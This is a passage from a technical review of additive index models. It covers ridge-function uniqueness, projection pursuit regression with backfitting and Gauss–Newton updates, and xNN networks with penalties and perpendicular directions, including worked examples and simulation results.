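The ambiguity is usually smaller with more inputs. Pinkus (2012) shows in *Smoothness and uniqueness in ridge function representation* that if every set of N directions is linearly independent, where N is the number of inputs, the largest possible degree is (K − 2)/(N − 1), rounded down. With ten inputs, ten such directions leave only constants free, and twenty leave polynomials of degree up to 2, compared with 18 for twenty directions and two inputs. But the higher limit of K − 2 can apply with any number of inputs if the directions all lie in one plane, as they do when every term uses the same two inputs. Sparse directions, though easier to read, are therefore more prone to this ambiguity.

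The theorem also helps when the analysts disagree about the directions. If we again subtract one sum from the other and combine terms with parallel directions, the theorem implies that any direction found in only one of the sums has a polynomial profile. A sine or an exponential is not a polynomial, so its direction must appear in every finite sum of continuous ridge functions that equals the function. Only the polynomial parts, such as products and squares, can be rewritten with different directions.

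This result also shows that a model limited to perpendicular directions cannot represent some sums of ridge functions exactly. For example, any sum for sin(x₁) + exp(x₁ + x₂) must contain the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are not perpendicular. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their perpendicularity constraint may be too restrictive for high accuracy, and suggest a looser version for future work.

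Buhmann and Pinkus describe how to calculate unknown directions from the function's derivatives at a single point, though they call the method "rather more theoretical than practical". For K terms, the calculation needs derivatives of order 2K − 1, which must be non-zero for every profile. A sum of two parabolas fails this requirement because their third derivatives are zero. Ten terms would require nineteenth derivatives, which no one could estimate from noisy data.

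Exact uniqueness also guarantees little about approximations. For x₁ between −1 and 1, the polynomial x₁ − x₁³/6 + x₁⁵/120 stays within 0.0002 of sin(x₁). Any polynomial of degree 5 in two inputs can be written as a sum of ridge functions along any six non-parallel directions. So six ridge functions can approximate sin(x₁) this closely even if none of them has the direction (1, 0).

### Sums that fit the data almost equally well

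Fitting a sum to finite, noisy data is harder than identifying one from a function known exactly. Peng and colleagues simulated count data from two cubic profiles in four inputs, with directions 45° apart, so the true sum met Yuan's conditions. With 400 observations and a logarithmic link, the average squared error in the directions was 42% of their squared length, equivalent to both being off by 38°. With 10,000 observations, it fell to 0.4%, equivalent to less than 4°. The fitted function was also poor at 400 observations, with a squared error of nearly half the true function's variance, so the wrong directions may mostly reflect a lack of data.

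Correlated inputs make the directions harder to find. If x₁ and x₂ have equal variance and correlation ρ, the correlation between x₁ and x₁ + x₂ is √((1 + ρ)/2). This is 0.71 when the inputs are uncorrelated, 0.87 when ρ = 0.5 and 0.97 when ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.9, a curve along (1, 0) and a suitably stretched curve along (1, 1) give similar predictions for most observations, even though the directions are 45° apart.

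Yang and colleagues simulated ten inputs with pairwise correlations of 0.5. In one scenario, the true function was the sum of a line, a parabola, an exponential and a sine along four perpendicular directions, so again only one sum met Yuan's conditions. An xNN without the perpendicularity constraint nevertheless split the sine into two similar components, while the constrained version recovered all four terms. With 10,000 observations, their average squared errors on new data were 1.005 and 1.004, of which noise accounted for 1. These errors were too close to provide a basis for choosing between the two sums. The experiment did not vary the correlation, so it does not show how much the correlation contributed to the splitting. A profile can also split between two nearly parallel directions when the inputs are independent.

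In another scenario, the unconstrained network mixed a linear term into its curved profiles. The true linear term's direction was not perpendicular to one of the other directions, which violates Yuan's first condition. The term could have been moved into the profile along that direction without changing the predictions, so no amount of data could have shown where it belonged. Yang and colleagues nevertheless treat the mixing as a failure to identify the true components.

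Generalized additive models have the same trouble with correlated inputs, although their directions are fixed. If some curve h₁(x₁) nearly equals another curve h₂(x₂) throughout the data, adding a multiple of h₁ to the profile of x₁ and subtracting the same multiple of h₂ from the profile of x₂ barely changes the fit. Statisticians call this concurvity. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) illustrates it with an outcome that depends directly on three inputs, X₁, X₅ and X₆. Since X₅ is almost exactly the square of another input, X₃, the curve X₃⁶ can replace the true term X₅³. Neural additive models had a typical error of 0.528 with the three correct inputs and 0.539 with X₃ in place of X₅, a gap about as large as the variation between training runs. The choice would matter to someone who planned to change X₅ without changing X₃.

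Making the directions perpendicular does not prevent concurvity, which can occur in a generalized additive model even though its raw inputs already have perpendicular directions. Concurvity depends on whether the weighted sums are correlated in the data, and two weighted sums can be strongly correlated even when their lists of weights are perpendicular.

When a model has too many terms, some profiles come out close to zero, as Ruan and Yuan (2010) point out in *Dimension reduction and parameter estimation for additive index models*. The direction of such a term hardly affects any prediction, so the data cannot determine it, and its bar chart is essentially noise. Their method tries to remove these terms completely. It predicted well in simulations, but Ruan and Yuan had discarded any set of true directions that was close to linearly dependent, so the results do not cover the cases where similar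 terms are hardest to separate.

Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several models that fit about equally well instead of a single one. For a sum of ridge functions, an analyst could fit the model repeatedly from different starting values and on different subsets of the data, then check which directions recur across the fits.

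## Fitting by projection pursuit

Fitting an additive index model means finding several directions and several profiles, and the best choice of each depends on the others. Projection pursuit regression simplifies this by looking for one ridge function at a time. Most of the work goes into searching for the direction. For any given direction, the profile is easy to find by plotting the outcome against the weighted sum and drawing a smooth curve through the points.

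Friedman and Stuetzle wanted to avoid a problem with averaging over nearby observations. If observations are spread evenly over a cube with ten inputs, a smaller cube that holds 10% of them has to cover about 80% of the range of every input, so the observations being averaged aren't close together. Fitting a curve to one weighted sum of the inputs avoids this problem because all the observations lie along a single axis.

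### One term at a time

The procedure has six steps:

1. Subtract the average outcome from every outcome. The results are the first residuals, r₁, …, r_n.
2. Pick a direction w and compute the weighted sum w·x_i for each observation.
3. Smooth the residuals against these weighted sums to get a curve S.
4. Score the direction by the share of the remaining variance that the curve explains, 1 − Σ(r_i − S(w·x_i))² / Σr_i².
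5. Adjust w and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the score stops rising.
6. If the best score is below a threshold, discard this term and stop. Otherwise, subtract the curve from the residuals and return to step 2.

Friedman and Stuetzle set the threshold at 0.1 in all their examples. The score is the fraction of the remaining variance that a new term explains, so once a model explains 90% of the variance, the next term needs to explain only one more percentage point to meet the threshold.

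The smoother in step 3 fits a short straight line to the neighbours of each point, leaving out the point itself so that its own value does not affect the fit there. Scatter around the curve, which ordinary smoothers treat as noise, may here come from another ridge function that the search has not found yet. A curve that followed this scatter closely would include part of that function in the wrong term, so Friedman and Stuetzle widen the smoothing window wherever the residuals vary most. The average window covered 30% of the observations in two of their examples and 10% in the third.

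Scoring a direction takes several passes over the data, so the search uses a method that needs no derivatives, adapted to directions of length 1. It starts from the raw input with the best score. If it ends at an unacceptable local optimum, where no small change of direction improves the score, it restarts from random directions.

For the San Jose pollution data, the procedure accepted two more terms after "temperature minus wind speed". One was essentially the wind direction at 4 a.m., with a weight of 0.91, and the other the wind direction at 4 p.m., with a weight of 0.96. Friedman and Stuetzle considered this last effect clearly small, if it existed at all. They also modelled data from a physics experiment, predicting the combined energy of three particles from six other measurements. With 500 observations, the procedure accepted nine terms, which explained over 99% of the variance.

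Friedman and Stuetzle considered it important that the result of every iteration can be plotted, which makes the model easier to interpret. The plots also help in choosing the window width and the number of terms. If a curve runs systematically above or below the points, the window is too wide, and if the residuals show no trend along a new direction, the term isn't worth adding. The pollution example supports the claim about interpretation, since each term has a short description in words. The particle example supports it less well, because Friedman and Stuetzle plotted three of the nine terms and noted that two were strongly curved, but did not explain what any of the weighted sums meant.

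### The product x₁x₂

Friedman and Stuetzle also generated 200 observations of x₁x₂ plus noise, with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The search found the direction (0.71, 0.70) and then (0.72, −0.69), each with a parabolic profile, and rejected a third term. The two fitted terms are almost exactly the two ridge functions in the formula for the product.

We can calculate what each term captures if there is no noise and the smoother is perfect. Neither raw input explains anything on its own. The best directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which tie. Suppose the search finds (1, 1) first, and write s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂, so that x₁x₂ = s²/4 − t²/4. For a fixed s, the points of the square lie on a segment along which t runs evenly from −(2 − |s|) to 2 − |s|. The average of t² on that segment is (2 − |s|)²/3, so the smoother produces the curve

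g(s) = s²/4 − (2 − |s|)²/12.

This curve explains 73% of the variance, but it differs from the correct parabola, s²/4. It rises by 4/3, from −⅓ at s = 0 to 1 at s = 2, while s²/4 rises by only 1. Near the corners where s = ±2, t has to be close to zero, so −t²/4 is at its highest there, and the curve along s includes that effect. Smoothing the residuals against t then raises the explained share to 94%. Both directions are now correct, and the missing 6% comes entirely from errors in the two curves.

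### Backfitting

Backfitting corrects such errors by re-estimating the earlier profiles after each new term. To update the profile g_k, subtract all the other terms from the outcome,

R_k = y − (the sum of g_m(w_m·x) over all m other than k),

and smooth R_k against w_k·x. Then do the same for the next profile, and keep cycling until the error stops falling. In the example, subtracting the curve along t removes most of the effect that the curve along s had absorbed, so the new curve along s is closer to s²/4. That in turn improves the next curve along t. The two curves converge to the correct parabolas, apart from a constant that can move between them, and the explained share reaches 100%.

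Backfitting can make a large difference on real data too, as it did to the first profile in the particle example. Peng and colleagues point out that errors in each term carry over to the others, so backfitting, which began as an option, is sometimes necessary for a good fit. Without it, a reader would also see a curve that mixes the effects of several weighted sums. But the 1981 procedure re-estimates only the profiles and leaves earlier directions unchanged.

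### The Gauss–Newton update of a direction

In *Classification and Multiple Regression Through Projection Pursuit*, Friedman (1985) replaced the derivative-free search with Gauss–Newton steps, an idea he credited to Andreas Buja. Each step improves the direction while the profile g stays fixed.

Let r_i now be the part of outcome i that the other terms leave unexplained. Let w₀ be the current direction and t_i = w₀·x_i. The aim is to find the w that minimises Σ(r_i − g(w·x_i))². For w close to w₀, we can replace the curve near t_i with its tangent:

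g(w·x_i) ≈ g(t_i) + g′(t_i)(w·x_i − t_i).

Substituting this and taking out the factor g′(t_i) turns the sum into

Σ g′(t_i)² (b_i − w·x_i)², where b_i = t_i + (r_i − g(t_i))/g′(t_i).

This is a weighted least-squares problem, an ordinary linear regression of the targets b_i on the inputs in which observation i has weight g′(t_i)². The target b_i is the position on the horizontal axis where the tangent reaches the height r_i. If the matrix X has one observation in each row and D is the diagonal matrix of weights, the solution is

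w = (XᵀDX)⁻¹XᵀDb.

For example, suppose the true function is (x₁ + 0.2x₂)², the current profile is t² and the current direction is (1, 0). At the point (1, 1), the outcome is 1.44, the prediction is 1 and the slope is 2, so the target is 1 + 0.44/2 = 1.22. At (1, −1), the outcome is 0.64 and the target is 0.82. Solving w₁ + w₂ = 1.22 and w₁ − w₂ = 0.82 gives w = (1.02, 0.20), which is already close to the true direction (1, 0.2).

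The weights are larger where the curve is steep, because a small change in the weighted sum changes the prediction a lot there, which makes those observations more informative about the direction. Observations where the curve is flat get zero weight and drop out of the regression. If the search for x₁x₂ starts from (1, 0), the ideal profile is completely flat, so all the weights are zero and the step is undefined. The search therefore has to start from another direction.

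Friedman takes only one step before smoothing again, because finding the best curve for the new direction requires little more computation than reusing the old curve. If a step increases the error, he halves the step until the error falls.

### Several outputs, and removing terms

Friedman's 1985 version also handles several outputs at once. Separate models for each output would require many directions and curves, so he lets all the outputs share the same ridge functions, and each output i has its own multipliers:

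prediction of yᵢ = average of yᵢ + βᵢ₁g₁(w₁·x) + … + βᵢ_K g_K(w_K·x).

*Wild Bootstrap Inference for Non-Negative Matrix Factorization with Random Effects* (2026) uses only four ridge functions to predict 43 outputs from flows through four Japanese hubs. The directions typically mix the hubs. One term relies mostly on Osaka and Fukuoka, and another combines Tokyo and Aichi. The paper concludes that interpretation depends on studying the curves, because no term corresponds to a single hub.

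Friedman also observed that a search that only adds terms doesn't always find them in the best order. His program therefore starts with more terms than necessary, drops the least important one, refits all the directions and profiles, and repeats. The user then picks a size based on how the error grows as terms are removed. The ppr function in the statistical language R uses essentially the same code. According to its documentation, it adds terms up to a maximum and then removes them until the requested number remains.

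The error of a projection pursuit model on the data used to fit it is a poor guide to how well it predicts. Friedman modelled four properties of 52 chemical elements from their position in the periodic table. A model with four terms left 6% of the variance unexplained, but 20% was unexplained when he left out each element in turn and predicted it from the others.

### Spline profiles

Friedman, Grosse and Stuetzle (1983), in *Multidimensional Additive Spline Approximation*, build each profile from splines, polynomial pieces that join smoothly at points called knots. For given directions and knots, the prediction is linear in the spline coefficients, so a single least-squares calculation can refit all the profiles together instead of cycling through them as backfitting does. Repeating this calculation for every candidate direction would be too slow, so the program searches with a faster moving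 average and solves the full problem only after choosing a direction.

They tested the method on 200 noisy observations of

10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − ½)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅,

together with a sixth input that has no effect. The average squared error was 26.7 for a constant prediction and fell to 6.71, 4.29, 1.87 and 0.97 with one to four terms, while the noise alone had a variance of 1. The first term captured the linear part and the second the parabola in x₃. The other two captured the interaction between x₁ and x₂. A reader could recover most of the formula from these four plots.

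The paper also proposes a test for whether a further term is real. A search over many directions always finds some apparent pattern, even in noise. The test is to shuffle the residuals among the observations, which destroys any relation to the inputs, and run the search again. Repeating this several times shows how large a gain can arise by chance.

### Choosing the number of terms with a penalty

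Ruan and Yuan choose the number of terms during the fit itself. They start from an upper limit M, which could come from an ordinary projection pursuit fit, and minimise

(1/n) Σ(y_i − f(x_i))² + λ(‖h₁‖ + … + ‖h_M‖),

where ‖h_k‖ measures the size and roughness of profile k. The penalty adds up the norms themselves rather than their squares. With squares, a profile close to zero would cost almost nothing and would usually stay in the model. With plain norms, the cost of a small profile is proportional to its size, so a profile that reduces the error by less than this becomes exactly zero. Cross-validation sets the strength of the penalty.

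On a standard dataset of 768 diabetes tests with eight inputs, the method kept three terms and misclassified 18.3% of cases in cross-validation. The first term gives weights larger than 0.3 in absolute value to age, blood pressure, body mass and family history, and smaller weights to three of the other inputs. The penalty limits the number of terms but doesn't reduce the number of inputs each term uses.

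### Starting directions from sliced inverse regression

A good starting point reduces the risk of ending at a poor local optimum. Sliced inverse regression, which Ker-Chau Li introduced in 1991, supplies candidate directions without fitting any curves. It first rescales the inputs so that they have unit variance and no correlation. It then sorts the observations by outcome, cuts them into slices and averages the inputs within each slice. If the outcome rises with 2x₁ + x₂, slices with high outcomes have high averages of both inputs, and the averages move along the direction (2, 1). The candidate directions are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in the covariance matrix of these averages, converted back to the original scale. The method's justification assumes that the inputs have a roughly elliptical distribution, such as the normal distribution.

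The method fails on x₁x₂ if the inputs are symmetric around zero. The points (x₁, x₂) and (−x₁, −x₂) have the same product and fall into the same slice, so the inputs in every slice average to zero and no direction stands out. The same happens with any sum of parabolas centred at zero. *An alternating determination-optimization approach* also points out that methods of this kind find only the set of all weighted combinations of the true directions, not the individual directions. For a sum with two directions among ten inputs, they identify a plane, and the search still has to find the two directions within it.

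### Known formulas as a test

A sum of ridge functions can be very accurate without revealing how a function works. Friedman generated 200 random triangles and approximated the ratio of each triangle's area to the area of the circle through its corners, using only the lengths of the three sides. Four ridge functions explained 99.88% of the variance, but he thought it unlikely that anyone could guess the true formula from them. The two most important terms had directions only 14° apart after the signs in one were reversed. One profile was almost a straight line and the other both rose and fell, so a reader has to combine two curves that depend on nearly the same quantity.

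Friedman, Grosse and Stuetzle had a more encouraging result with a function of 19 inputs from mathematical genetics. They sampled 200 points in a small region around the function's minimum, where a single ridge function cut the average squared error from 13.3 to 0.78. They noted that this structure would be hard to see in the function's definition. The fit describes the function only in that region.

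### Local optima, greedy choices and cost

Friedman and Stuetzle argued that a local optimum does "no great harm" as long as the term is acceptable, because the next search can pick up whatever that term missed. This is reasonable for prediction, but a poor direction leaves the reader with extra terms to interpret.

Even a perfect search can pick the wrong direction, because it maximises the gain from one term without considering later terms. Take x₁³ + x₂³ with independent standard normal inputs. The direction (1, 0) explains 50% of the variance, but (1, 1) explains 70%, so the procedure starts with the total x₁ + x₂. The remainder is an interaction between the total and the difference of the inputs. Any two-term sum for this function has to use the raw inputs, so a model that keeps (1, 1) needs at least three terms, and refitting the profiles doesn't help. Friedman's later program can move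 or drop the unnecessary direction, though it may still get stuck. Friedman and Stuetzle suggested fitting curves in the raw inputs first and free directions afterwards, which would find the two cubes immediately in this example.

The smoother affects the directions as well as the curves. If it is too stiff to follow a profile, the part it misses can look like a new term. Friedman, Grosse and Stuetzle warn that finding nearly the same direction twice can be a sign of too few knots. ppr offers three smoothing methods, and its documentation describes the code as "extremely sensitive to the compiler used", so the same data can give different answers on different machines. Anyone interpreting the weights should check that they stay about the same with a different smoother.

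Functions without preferred directions are difficult for every version. On a test surface with several separate peaks, the spline method's errors were about ten times those of the best competing methods. On a surface that was a single smooth step along a diagonal, its errors were about ten times smaller.

The computing time grows roughly as K · N · n log n for K terms, N inputs and n observations, since each candidate direction requires sorting the data again. Peng and colleagues compared one implementation of projection pursuit with gradient descent on 2,000 simulated observations. Gradient descent adjusts all the directions and profiles together in small steps. With four inputs and two terms, projection pursuit took 0.01 seconds and gradient descent took 0.12. With 50 inputs and ten terms, projection pursuit took 4.3 seconds and gradient descent took 1.3, and projection pursuit had five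 times the squared error in the fitted function.

Neither method recovered the directions in that larger problem. The average errors were equivalent to being off by about 70°. The design probably contributed, because the inputs came from a 50-dimensional ball of radius 1, so the weighted sums typically differed from zero by only about 0.14. Over such a short range the cubic profiles are almost straight lines, and a sum of linear ridge functions can be written using many different sets of directions.

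### Current uses

Projection pursuit is still used to imitate computer simulations when a single run can take days. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) includes a Bayesian version among the main methods. Bayesian methods produce a range of plausible models instead of one best fit, which helps when only a few runs are feasible.

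*Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) uses the same stepwise search to estimate how much more likely a point is under one probability distribution than under another. Its model is a product of ridge functions, so the model's logarithm is a sum of ridge functions.

*FRAPPE* (Jacobellis and Yadwadkar, 2026) uses projection pursuit to compress images. Its encoder computes 21 kinds of weighted sum from patches of pixels. Training adds these one at a time and fits each to the error that remains in the reconstructed image. It then freezes the directions found so far and retrains the decoder, a deep network that turns the weighted sums back into an image. This resembles backfitting with fixed directions. The earliest sums carry the most information, so a device can send just the first few when bandwidth is limited. At about 0.1 bits per pixel, the encoder was 47 times faster than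 the standard AVIF format, with better perceptual quality. But the decoder combines all the weighted sums nonlinearly, so the whole model is not a sum of ridge functions and its parts cannot be read as separate curves.

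## Neural networks with one subnetwork per ridge function

Projection pursuit searches for one ridge function at a time and smooths the data again for every direction it tries. A neural network can adjust all the directions and profiles together. In 2018, Vaughan and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo designed the xNN to do this, partly because banking regulators expect a model's behaviour to agree with business knowledge, which is hard to check in an unreadable network.

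### The layers of an xNN

The network computes

f(x) = μ + γ₁h₁(w₁·x) + … + γ_K h_K(w_K·x)

in three stages:

1. The projection layer has K nodes. Node k multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It applies no curve, so its output is exactly the weighted sum w_k·x.
2. Each weighted sum goes into its own subnetwork, which has one input and one output. Subnetwork k computes h_k(w_k·x).
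3. The combination layer is a single node. It multiplies the output of each subnetwork by a number γ_k and adds up the results, along with a constant μ.

The profile of term k is therefore γ_k h_k. For a yes-or-no outcome, the final sum can also pass through a link function.

Vaughan and colleagues found that the internal design of the subnetworks mattered little. Two hidden layers of 12 and 6 units were enough for their simulations. Such a subnetwork has 109 parameters, so an xNN with ten inputs and five subnetworks has 601, but a reader only has to look at fifty weights and five curves.

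The xNN is modular because each subnetwork takes in one number, outputs one number and has no connection to any other subnetwork. One can therefore draw a profile from its subnetwork alone, by plotting the output times γ_k over a range of inputs. Changing the parameters inside one subnetwork changes only that subnetwork's curve. In a fully connected network, each unit in the second hidden layer combines the outputs of all the units in the first, so its output generally depends on many weighted sums and cannot be shown as a single curve.

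A PNAM's separate subnetworks add parameters and can slow training. Phan and colleagues estimate that it has about K times as many parameters as an ordinary network with layers of the same size, and can take up to K times as long to train unless the subnetworks run in parallel.

### Training all the terms together

Gradient descent works through the data in small batches. For each batch, it calculates how the error would change with every number in the network, then moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that reduces the error. For one observation with error e = f(x) − y, the derivatives of the squared error are

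∂e²/∂γ_k = 2e · h_k(w_k·x),

∂e²/∂w_k = 2e · γ_k h_k′(w_k·x) · x.

The second formula contains the slope of the curve, as Friedman's Gauss–Newton step does, so observations on steep parts of a curve have the most influence on its direction. The error e comes from the whole sum, so each term's update depends on the current fit of the others. Each direction can also keep changing throughout training, whereas the original projection pursuit procedure fixes each direction before searching for the next.

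The practical advantages that Vaughan and colleagues list include that the dataset doesn't have to fit in memory, the training can use graphics processors, and the software supplies exact derivatives of the fitted function. Yang and colleagues add that alternating between directions and profiles becomes extremely slow on large samples. The stagewise procedure finds the best direction for the current profile, then the best profile for that direction. Peng and colleagues doubt that this precision is necessary, and it seems wasteful when both are about to change again.

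Backfitting, like joint training, fits each term in light of the others. It trains each subnetwork in turn on the residuals that the others leave. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) compares several ways of fitting additive networks on raw inputs. Training each subnetwork separately on the outcome and then combining them linearly gave an error of 0.499, close to that of linear regression. Each subnetwork had learned the average outcome for its own input, so the combination double-counted effects that correlated inputs share. Backfitting reached 0.380 and joint training 0.388, a difference that the paper attributes to noise. *neuralGAM* (2025), an R package, also uses backfitting and trains each subnetwork for one pass over the data at each turn. The directions in these models are fixed, so the comparison doesn't test how well backfitting or joint training searches for them.

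Joint training can still end at a poor local optimum. Phan and colleagues stress that their approximation theorem proves that accurate sums exist, not that gradient descent will find them. They find it somewhat encouraging that many different sets of directions can represent the same function, since training has to find only one of them. But this is a drawback for a reader, because the set that training finds may be no better than many others.

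### The two L1 penalties

Vaughan and colleagues add two penalties to the prediction error:

λ₁(sum of all |w_kj|) + λ₂(|γ₁| + … + |γ_K|),

where w_kj is the weight of input j in direction k. Penalties on absolute values are called L1 penalties. Reducing a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 saves as much as reducing it from 1.02 to 1.01, so even small weights have to earn their place by improving the predictions. The first penalty removes bars from the bar charts. The second switches off whole subnetworks, so an analyst can start with more than the function needs.

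However, halving γ_k and doubling h_k halves that term's share of the second penalty without changing any prediction. A subnetwork can likewise compensate for smaller weights in w_k by stretching its curve. Yang and colleagues criticised the 2018 design for leaving the scale of γ_k and h_k open, and their own version fixes that scale.

### Three simulations

Vaughan and colleagues tested the xNN on three functions whose inputs were independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. The first was a sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves:

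y = x₁ + ½(3x₂² − 1) + ½(5x₃³ − 3x₃).

Two further inputs had no effect. Of the network's five subnetworks, one learned the straight line and used only x₁, another learned the parabola and used only x₂, and a third learned the cubic and used only x₃. The penalties switched off the other two subnetworks. This was an easy test, since the true function is a generalized additive model and the first penalty favours directions with a single non-zero weight. The true function also meets Yuan's conditions for uniqueness, so the test had a single right answer.

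The second function contained a product:

y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂² + 0.5x₃x₄ + 0.3x₅² + noise.

A sixth input had no effect. The network started with 20 subnetworks and ended with five active ones, a line for x₁ and four parabolas. One parabola was a function of x₂ and another of x₅. The other two together represented the product x₃x₄, with equal weights on both inputs in one direction and weights of opposite sign in the other. The average squared error on new data was 0.0028, of which noise accounted for 0.0025. The difference is about 0.2% of the function's variance.

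Vaughan and colleagues regard this as a successful recovery of the true function, which is right for the product as a whole. But the two parabolas are one of many pairs that would give the same product, so the data cannot have determined the relative heights of the bars for x₃ and x₄.

This simulation also reveals a weakness in the paper's conditional effect plot, which shows how the prediction changes with one input while all the others stay at zero, their average. The plot is flat for both x₃ and x₄ because their product is zero whenever either of them is zero. A reader who used only this plot would conclude that neither input matters, although their product accounts for about 20% of the function's variance. The two parabolas and their weights do show the interaction.

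The third function was

y = exp(x₁) · sin(x₂) + noise,

with two further inputs that had no effect. No finite sum of ridge functions equals exp(x₁) sin(x₂), as the derivative test for two inputs shows. For a direction (a, b) of length 1, the operator b∂/∂x₁ − a∂/∂x₂ turns the function into exp(x₁) sin(x₂ − φ), where the angle φ depends on the direction. Each operator only shifts the sine, so applying more of them never gives zero.

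An xNN with ten subnetworks nevertheless had an error of 0.0122, against 0.01 from noise. The excess is less than half a percent of the function's variance. Only two ridge functions contributed:

f(x) ≈ f₂(−0.43x₁ + 0.33x₂) + f₅(0.46x₁ + 0.34x₂).

A calculation with exponentials shows why two curves can be enough. The sum

0.57 exp(x₁ + 0.75x₂) − 0.57 exp(x₁ − 0.75x₂)

differs from exp(x₁) sin(x₂) by an average squared error of about 0.0024, and its weights have nearly the same proportions as the network's. But changing 0.75 to 0.5 and 0.57 to 0.88 brings the error down to about 0.0016. The ratio of the weights that the network found is therefore not a property of the true function. It belongs to one of many good approximations.

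Vaughan and colleagues use this simulation to distinguish "model recoverability" from "explainability". A model with high recoverability reveals the process that generated the data. An explainable model shows how it approximates that process, even if the process works differently. They consider the third xNN explainable but not high in recoverability. They also concede that in practice a user never knows how far a fitted xNN has recovered the true process. Its curves and weights are reliable evidence of how the xNN predicts, but any claim about the mechanism behind the data needs separate support.

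### Constraints on directions and curves

Yang and colleagues thought that the additive form was not enough to make a model readable. They cite a standard textbook's view that additive index models are generally hard to interpret, and argue that interpretability has to come from further constraints. Their 2019 version of the xNN minimises

prediction error + λ₁(‖w₁‖₁ + … + ‖w_K‖₁) + λ₂(|γ₁| + … + |γ_K|) + λ₃(Ω(h₁) + … + Ω(h_K)),

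where ‖w_k‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights in direction k. The last part penalises rough curves. For n observations,

Ω(h_k) = (1/n) Σ h_k″(w_k·x_i)²,

the average squared second derivative of the curve.

The network's directions must also have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another, and each h_k must have mean zero and mean square 1 over the data.

When the directions have a fixed length, the network has to concentrate the weights on fewer inputs to reduce the first penalty, because it can no longer shrink every weight. For a direction of length 1 in ten inputs, the sum of absolute weights is 1 if the direction uses a single input and 3.16 if it uses all ten equally.

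The requirement on h_k closes the loophole in the second penalty. During training, a normalisation step subtracts the mean of each subnetwork's outputs over the current batch and divides by their standard deviation. h_k therefore can't be doubled, and |γ_k| equals the standard deviation of the term's contribution. Yang and colleagues rank the terms by importance ratio, which is |γ_k| divided by the sum of all the |γ| values. This ratio differs from a term's share of the variance. If two uncorrelated terms have multipliers of 3 and 1, their importance ratios are 75% and 25%, but they account for 90% and 10% of the variance.

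A straight line has zero roughness. Adding the ripple 0.1 sin(10t) to a curve moves it by at most 0.1, but the ripple's squared second derivative averages about 50 over full waves. With the default λ₃ of one millionth, this ripple would add only 0.00005 to the objective, so the penalty mainly discourages much sharper wiggles.

### Keeping the directions perpendicular

An ordinary gradient step would change the lengths of the directions and the angles between them. Yang and colleagues therefore rotate the directions, using a formula called the Cayley transform. Let W be the matrix with the directions as its columns, so that the requirement on the directions becomes WᵀW = I. Let G be the matrix of derivatives of the objective with respect to W, and let

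A = GWᵀ − WGᵀ.

For a step of size τ, the new directions are the columns of

W_new = (I + τA/2)⁻¹(I − τA/2)W.

Transposing A only reverses its sign. Write B = τA/2, so that Bᵀ = −B, and let Q = (I + B)⁻¹(I − B) be the matrix that multiplies W. Then

QᵀQ = (I + B)(I − B)⁻¹(I + B)⁻¹(I − B) = I,

because all four factors are built from B alone and can change places. It follows that W_newᵀW_new = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW = I, whatever the step size.

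Suppose there are two inputs, the current directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and B has the rows (0, −½) and (½, 0). The new directions are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which still have length 1 and are still perpendicular. A straight step of the same size, W − τAW, would have given (1, −1) and (1, 1), each 1.41 long. Steps in real training are much smaller.

For a small τ, the rotation also improves the fit, lowering the objective on the current batch at a rate of half the sum of the squared entries of A. If A is zero, no small rotation of this kind can improve the objective to first order.

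The training algorithm, SOS-BP, starts from a random set of perpendicular directions. For each batch, it rotates the directions with the Cayley transform, updates the other parameters by gradient descent and normalises the curves. It stops when the error on a separate validation set no longer improves, then removes the weakest subnetworks and retrains the rest. There can be no more subnetworks than inputs, because N inputs allow at most N perpendicular directions. Yang and colleagues suggest using no more than ten.

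### How the recovered parts changed

The 2019 network improved most clearly in the simulation where the 2018 network had split a sine, the largest of the four terms, into two similar components. The 2019 network recovered the sine as a single curve.

A trigonometric identity shows how easily a sine can split. Let s = w·x, and let d = δ·x be a second weighted sum with small weights δ. Then

½ sin(s + d) + ½ sin(s − d) = sin(s) cos(d).

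If d stays between −0.1 and 0.1, cos(d) is at least 0.995, so two sines with the directions w + δ and w − δ and multipliers of ½ give almost the same predictions as one sine with the direction w and a multiplier of 1. The penalty on the multipliers doesn't prevent this because it is the same in both cases. A reader would mistake one effect for two. The perpendicularity requirement rules this out because the two directions are nearly parallel.

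In the simulation where the 2018 network mixed a linear term into its curved profiles, neighbouring directions were 84° apart instead of 90°. The 2019 network recovered the main curve almost correctly and approximated the other two terms well. This suggests that the perpendicularity constraint still works when the directions are not quite perpendicular, but the test was mild because 84° is close to 90°.

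The other four simulated functions were not sums of ridge functions. For exp(2 tanh(x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄)), the 2019 network found two groups of parabolas, close to the formulas for x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. A reader could see which inputs interact, but not that the true function applies another curve to the weighted sum of the two products. Another function multiplies a power that depends on x₁x₂ by a square root that depends on x₃. The network again found parabolas for x₁x₂ and a curve like a square root for x₃, but it added these parts instead of multiplying them.

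The last function was

sin[½π(−x₁ + 2x₃ + x₄)] · exp[½(x₂ + x₃ − x₄)].

A sine-like curve, with a direction that used x₁, x₃ and x₄, had an importance ratio above 80%. The two weighted sums in the formula have directions about 76° apart, so a network with perpendicular directions cannot reproduce them exactly. The 2018 network predicted this function slightly better, but its directions were harder to interpret. The plots for each function come from a single run, and Yang and colleagues note that results can differ slightly between runs.

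They also applied the 2019 network to about seven million loan applications to the online lender LendingClub, roughly 1.4 million of them successful, and trained it on 40% of the applications. The trained network used only one input in each term, although this was not imposed, so it was a generalized additive model. The applicant's risk score had an importance ratio of 45.2%, and its curve favoured scores of around 700. Employment length came second with 21.9%, mostly because of applicants with less than two years of work. These plots are easy to read, but the example provides little evidence about free directions, because the trained network did not use them.

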